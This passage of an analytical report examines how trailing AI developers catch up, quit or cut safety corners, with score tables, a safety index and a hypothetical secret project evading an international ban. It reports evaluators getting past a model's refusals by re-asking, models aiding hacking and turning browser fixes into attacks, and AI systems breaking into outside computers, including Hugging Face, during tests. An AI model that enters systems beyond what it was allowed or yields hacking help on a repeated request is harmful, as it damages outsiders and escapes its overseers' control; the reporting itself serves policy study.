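
| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Computing power for training (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.0 | 21 |
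| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 (speculative) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

DeepSeek matched Anthropic's score three months later with about an eighth of the computing power. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with perhaps an eleventh. These figures cover only training the finished model, but developers use most of their computing power for experiments. So a follower saves less on its whole budget than the table implies.

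Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with little computing power can keep up. Such a developer can copy methods, because leaders publish some of them, researchers talk and change jobs, and a leader's success shows that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers produced their own within months.

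A follower can also train its model on answers from a leader's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that the practice reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap. It works less well for much smaller models, and a leader can limit it by giving its best model only to selected customers.

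Neither method can take a follower past the leader, because the leader has to get there first. To overtake, the follower needs better methods of its own. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of computing power pushes developers to try risky new methods, while a leader loses more when one of its much larger training runs fails. The models of risk-taking predict this kind of gambling, which need not involve neglecting safety. Still, most of the big advances so far, including reasoning models, have come from the developers with the most computing power.

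### Developers that stopped

Cheap imitation also hurts a follower, because customers can soon get a similar model from somebody else for less. Between March 2024 and April 2025, six well-known developers gave up trying to build the most capable general models:

| Developer | Date | What happened | Reason its managers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff, and the company turned to business customers | Its new chief executive later said it would not compete to build the next generation of models |
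| Adept (US) | June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team, and licensed its technology | Training its own general models would have taken too much attention away from its product and into fundraising |
| Character.AI (US) | August 2024 | Google hired its two founders and licensed its technology | Other developers' models had become good enough to use, and training its own had become too expensive |
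| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September 2024 | It turned to helping companies and governments use AI | Having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment |
| 01.AI (China) | January 2025 | It stopped training very large models and moved staff to a joint laboratory with Alibaba | Only big technology companies could afford such models |
| Baichuan (China) | April 2025 | It narrowed its work to medicine, where it still trains models | It had spread itself too thinly |

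Most of these managers blamed the cost of continuing and the poor business prospects of being in second place, the same conditions that make a laggard quit in Liu's model and in the early patent-race models. Few mentioned the size of the gap. Inflection released a model twelve days before Microsoft hired its founders, and claimed that the model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Public explanations are weak evidence, though, because managers would rather announce a new strategy than admit defeat.

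Contest models also leave out the offers that the three American companies received. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, and Google reportedly paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion. In the models, a laggard that quits gets nothing more, but these founders were paid to leave and went on doing similar work for a richer competitor. Their companies' exits reduced the number of developers more than they reduced total effort.

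### Developers that kept going

Meta can pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue. In January 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's table, against 157.7 for the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta had long argued for open weights, but it released Muse Spark only as a closed model.

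It can be hard to say which AI developer is behind. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has trailed in results while leading in equipment, so it had reason to think it could still catch up. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, and GPT-5 beat it a month later, although Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power to train. SpaceX also owns Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

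The French developer Mistral has far less money. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. A year later Anthropic was spending that much on computing in under three weeks. Mistral can sell to European companies and governments that don't want to depend on American suppliers, and those customers may stay even if its models are not the best.

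Chinese developers kept releasing models at a fast pace. Z.ai released five versions of its GLM series between December 2025 and August 2026, and its score rose from 144.6 to 149.9 over the first four months. It did so even though its co-founder Tang Jie had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Z.ai and MiniMax also went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave them money to continue.

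These companies can earn money without leading. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Trailing companies' models are often cheaper too. At list prices, AISI's long attack simulation cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Revenue from such models works like the stage prizes in Konrad and Kovenock's race, which keep a player spending when it has little chance of the final prize.

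Most of the developers that stayed seem to differ from those that left in having a rich owner or a product that sells even when it is second best. But this pattern is based on about a dozen companies, and Character.AI left even though it had millions of users. The measured lag of four to seven months also describes only the best of the developers that stayed. Similarly, the laggards that stayed in the disk drive industry looked more determined than laggards in general.

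### Do the followers take less care?

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as risk assessment and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba scored lower, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

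The three leaders in capability therefore also have the three best grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (December 2025) had already described a growing divide between these three and the rest. Part of the divide is about disclosure, because the reviewers relied mostly on what companies make public, so a company that tests carefully and publishes little would get a poor grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral responded that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, as quoted in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

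Position in the race also explains little of how the other six developers rank. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although xAI has the largest data centre. Z.ai, which makes the strongest open-weight model for hacking, ranked above xAI.

Tests of the models, which don't depend on what companies disclose, also found weak safeguards among followers. Kimi K3 helped AISI and its American counterpart with hacking without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past this by asking again. These results reflect both the developers' work on safeguards and their decision to release the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Releasing the weights helps a follower win users but is riskier for outsiders. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Epoch AI found that the model could turn published security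 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Much of the harm from such attacks would fall on strangers, as in the version of the corner-cutting example in which the firm never worked carefully.

Some trailing developers have nevertheless delayed or restricted releases. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security. In the post, which appears in English in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he argues that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that a company that neglects this will fall behind.

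If Zuckerberg is right, a trailing developer gains little ground by cutting corners and has no reason to do it. His argument applies to harm that customers notice. It is weaker for harm to other people, though he also mentions legal liability. Nobody outside Meta has shown how much Meta lost by the delay or what the extra work achieved. Zuckerberg also had a self-interested reason to make the claim, because he was answering rivals who wanted the whole industry to slow down.

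Those rivals had just had the year's most serious known incidents. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) links their call for a slowdown to a summer in which systems from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside computers. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models' hacking skills. Only very capable systems can do this sort of damage by themselves, so a careless trailing developer may have fewer accidents than a careful leader. The leaders also published their incidents, and a company that shares little might not have.

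민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that, according to the index, the leaders had also recently weakened or dropped commitments to stop development if risks passed a certain level. These leaders were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute worried that this would pressure other companies to lower their standards. The grades show that followers disclose less and probably do less on safety, but one assessment of nine companies can't show that being behind is the cause. Companies with less money may have smaller safety teams, and differences in national rules could also matter.

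### A company, a state laboratory and a secret project

Whether a trailing developer quits or takes bigger risks depends on the value of winning, the running costs, the chance of closing the gap, and who bears the harm from accidents. These factors differ between a company, a government-funded laboratory, and a secret project that violates an international ban.

A company can earn money without being first, but only while its models are close enough to the frontier to sell. The cost of staying close rises quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year. A company without a rich owner has to repeatedly persuade investors, who can see the same test scores as everyone else. It will probably quit when they stop funding it or when a leader makes a good offer, which may be well before its researchers lose hope. The danger to customers and the threat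 of lawsuits give it some reason to be careful, but less reason to consider harm to people who aren't its customers.

**A state-backed laboratory** may be worth funding even if it never leads, just as the Soviet Union had reason to build an atomic bomb after the United States did. A government may want AI that a foreign supplier cannot switch off, and it doesn't need the laboratory to make a profit. Chips then limit the laboratory more than money does, and American export controls make chips hard for China to buy. Such a laboratory can learn about the leader from public tests and perhaps from spies, so it will probably prefer copying the leader to trying an approach that is unlikely to work. It can also hide accidents and protect itself from lawsuits.

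A trailing developer may lower its aims without closing. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, which is funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, with 180 billion parameters. The largest model in its 2024 Falcon 3 series had 10 billion parameters, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion. Smaller models cost less to run and may have been more useful, so the change does not necessarily mean that the institute was discouraged.

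**A secret project** is a matter of inference. No international ban on advanced AI exists, and nobody has observed a project working against one.

A secret project could begin with the best open model available when the ban took effect, because, as AISI points out, a developer cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them. Suppose that this model is six months behind the leader, that the project has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and that progress is proportional to computing power. If the leader ignored the ban, the gap would grow by almost eleven months a year. If the leader obeyed, the project would catch up after five years. A ban that stops the leader therefore removes a distant laggard's main reason to give up.

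The ban would also make catching up more expensive. Leading developers would stop releasing new models that the project could learn from, and might stop publishing their methods. The project would have to buy chips and electricity without attracting attention, and a larger project would be easier to find. It could not sell its models openly, so it would have no income to fund the work before the end. A government that only wanted a good model might use the open one and save the money.

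Without new releases from rivals to test, the project also couldn't tell whether the former leader had really stopped or whether another secret project was ahead. Even if it believed it had no rival to race, it would have a reason to hurry, because each extra month would bring another chance of being discovered. It could not invite outside evaluators in, and every safety specialist it hired would be another person who might reveal the project. It would have a strong reason to prevent accidents that outsiders would notice, since those would expose it, but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to it.
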